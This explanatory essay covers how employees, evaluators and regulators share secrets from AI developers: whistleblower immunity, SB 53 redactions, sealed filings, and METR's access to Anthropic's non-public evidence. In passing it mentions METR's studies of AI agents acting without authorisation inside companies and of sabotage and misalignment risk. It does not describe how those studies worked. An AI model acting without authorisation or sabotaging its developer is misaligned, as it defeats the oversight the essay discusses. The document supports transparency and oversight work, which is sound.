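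The immunity covers secrets that an employee gives a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, so a lawyer is the safest outsider to show a document to. The lawyer can work out which facts are secret and who can lawfully receive them. If the lawyer needs technical help, asking an expert a hypothetical question is safer than sharing the secret, because the immunity doesn't clearly extend to the expert.

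### A summary that says where to look

An employee can often tell an agency where the evidence is instead of handing it over. A useful summary identifies the false statement or broken rule, gives dates, names the relevant files and the people who keep them, and separates what she saw from what she inferred. The agency can then demand the files from the company.

This is better for both sides than attaching the files. The employee avoids most of the legal risk of copying, and the company can't sue her over a document it handed over itself. The company can also mark the pages as confidential before handing them over.

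*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to treaties. It lists staff whistleblowing among six ways countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, alongside devices that monitor AI chips, interviews and spying. The whistleblower programmes would be "narrowly scoped" and "non-public". Under limits of this kind, an employee describes the violation and tells inspectors where to look, but transfers no models, data or code. Without such limits, a government would have good reason to refuse, because a programme for reporting violations to foreign inspectors could also be used to steal its best models.

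Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start sooner than most of the technical methods, but they are unsure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A tip about where to look is also of little use unless the recipient can check it. Under a treaty, monitoring devices might confirm that a secret training run took place in the data centre an employee named. California's attorney general has no such devices and would have to rely on a subpoena.

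### Redaction under SB 53

Sometimes a recipient needs the document itself but not all of it. The employee's lawyer can remove the secret passages from a copy and keep the original. Electronic files require some care, because a black box drawn over a sentence may leave the text underneath, where anyone can copy it.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Developers may redact these documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.

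A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. An employee or an official can therefore see that something is missing. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so the attorney general can still demand the original long after the model's release. But nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, and the statute gives the public no right to see the original.

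The rule also doesn't cover information that a company never put in the document. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, but a summary can leave out a great deal without any redactions. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR says in its updated review of the report that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

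### Court orders and inspections

In a lawsuit, a judge, rather than the company, can decide what stays secret. An employee has immunity for disclosing a trade secret in a document filed under seal, and her lawyer normally also files a public copy with only the secret parts removed. In federal court, the owner can explain why a claimed trade secret should stay confidential before the judge allows its disclosure.

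In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal court documents that bear on the outcome of a case. Protecting a trade secret can be such a reason, but the risk of embarrassment is not enough on its own. The case concerned a police detective who said the city had punished him for reporting misconduct.

Sealing limits what the public can see in the court's files, while a protective order limits what each side may do with the material it gets from the other. The federal court for northern California, which includes San Francisco, publishes a model order for cases involving highly sensitive information. The order lets a company restrict some documents to the other side's lawyers and approved experts. Under its stricter rules for source code, the experts read the code in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet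 connection, and can ask for paper copies of limited portions.

A similar arrangement would work for model weights. If the two sides disagreed about what a model could do, an expert could test it on the company's computers and leave with notes but no copy. An agency could also inspect records on the company's premises. This keeps the secret off the agency's computers, but the company may learn a lot from which files the inspectors open, and inspectors can easily miss things when they have little time.

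### The terms on which evaluators see secrets

Outside evaluators already work inside AI companies under contract. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the evidence itself because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate.

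The contract terms determine how much the public learns from such access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. A veto is still a bad term, because if a company used it, the public might never learn that the review existed.

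METR got better terms for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

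The right to describe redactions can reassure readers as well as warn them. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Each evaluator is another place secrets can leak from. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models. In May, other attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026), which disclosed both incidents in August, believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both near misses and increased its spending on security.

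### What readers could check in METR's assessment

METR worked on the Anthropic study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

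METR published these conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers could still check part of the argument. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis of test scores put the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Readers can see from these results that the evidence for some acceleration is fairly good but the figure of two is rough. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

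Outsiders can't check the test scores of unreleased models, which matter for judging how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely. He also says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down. That analysis may be the most important part for anyone trying to predict the next year.

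The study is a good test of tiered disclosure because almost all the conditions were favourable. The evaluator was expert, the company cooperated, and both broadly agreed on the conclusion. Even so, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The study did not involve a whistleblower, but OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who had worked with METR shows that staff who help evaluators can run risks too.

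### An example: falsified test results

Suppose a large AI developer releases a model and states in its transparency report that the model gave novices useful help with a biological weapon in 4 of 200 trials. The engineer who ran the trials remembers that the graders recorded 62 successes. She opens the results spreadsheet as part of her job and finds that a manager changed 58 of them to failures two days before publication.

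SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the difference between 2 per cent and 31 per cent is surely material. She therefore genuinely suspects that the company broke the law, as the federal immunity requires, even though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in the grading instructions. She is also almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53, because she tests dangerous capabilities.

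| Recipient | What she provides | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Her lawyer | The published report, the two totals, the spreadsheet's edit history, and what her manager told her | Prompts, the model's answers, weights and the training method |
| California's attorney general | A two-page summary with both totals, the date of the change, the location of the spreadsheet and the names of people who can explain it | Prompts and answers, unless the office asks for them |
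| A court, if the company dismisses her and she sues | A public complaint that she reported a false safety result, with the spreadsheet under seal | Prompts and answers, which her lawyer can demand from the company under a protective order |
| The public | Nothing confidential | Unpublished totals, prompts, answers and colleagues' names |

The two totals are probably not trade secrets, and a court would be unlikely to enforce her confidentiality agreement against a report of fraud to the attorney general. She would therefore be fairly safe in sending her summary even if a judge disagreed with her about the immunity.

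The attorney general would first order the company to preserve the spreadsheet and its edit history. If the employee's lawyer has already recorded a cryptographic hash of the file, the hash would reveal any later change.

Somebody has to read some of the model's answers to find out whether the 58 changes were honest, and those answers could be dangerous. An expert could read them at the company's offices and might not need to read them all. If half of the changes were dishonest, a random sample of ten would miss every dishonest one less than once in 2,000 tries. If only six were dishonest, the sample would miss them all about 30 per cent of the time. A small sample can therefore detect a large fraud, but it can't clear the manager completely.

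An outside evaluator can also catch such errors. METR (2026), which had access to non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no" in its February risk report. This error was much less serious and looks like carelessness, but few readers of the published summary could have noticed it.

The public would learn the least from the engineer because she would have little protection if she told a reporter, and the manager might also sue her for defamation if she was wrong. The public would have to wait for a court filing, a statement from the attorney general or a correction from the company. That could take months, and people would keep using the model in the meantime.

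### When a summary is too vague

A summary that leaves out too much to protect the secret can be too vague to act on. If the engineer wrote only that her company was "misleading people about safety", an official with hundreds of other reports would probably put hers aside. The two totals and the location of the spreadsheet make her report worth investigating.

But the same details can identify her if few people can open the edit history. Leaving out documents may make her easier to identify, because anyone with access could have leaked a spreadsheet, but only someone in the room can describe what the manager said. An employee who wants to remain anonymous should rely on written records that many people could have seen, even if her memories of a conversation are better evidence.

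Summaries also lose their qualifications as they reach more people. METR's finding concerned well-specified tasks and had a wide range of uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A whistleblower should expect her warning to lose its qualifications too, so she should make sure that its shortest version is still true.

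### When redaction hides embarrassment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to tell a secret from an awkward fact. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one important indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

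That admission of doubt probably wouldn't have helped a competitor. It would have helped readers, because the company had set itself an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. Leaving the doubt out doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding anything, since simplifying a report for the public loses some nuance, and the company's central estimate was in fact below two. But only someone who had read both versions could notice the difference.

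The best remedy is therefore to have an independent person compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR did this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and judged that Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions and had marked them accurately. SB 53 requires no such check. Legislators could add one by letting the attorney general appoint a reviewer to examine a sample of redactions each year, with the power to order publication of any that hid merely embarrassing material.

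Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusted reviewers are enough. She argues that the study of whether people could lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods, so an evaluator can't verify a company's claims the way an accountant verifies its books. If outside scientists can't see the evidence, they can't find the mistakes in it or develop better standards. This is a serious objection to relying on a single evaluator, but a weaker argument for publishing everything, because some of the evidence would show competitors how to develop AI faster, and faster development is part of the danger that worries her.

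A company could show confidential material to more people than a single evaluator, without making it public, if those people are bound to secrecy. The chair of Britain's House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic in November for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off".

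Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. He is right that publishing the material and sharing it in confidence are separate questions. But a committee of politicians is a riskier recipient than a specialist evaluator, so Anthropic could reasonably ask who would read the report and how the committee would store it. Anthropic could also let a few members and a technical adviser read the report at its London office, without taking a copy away.
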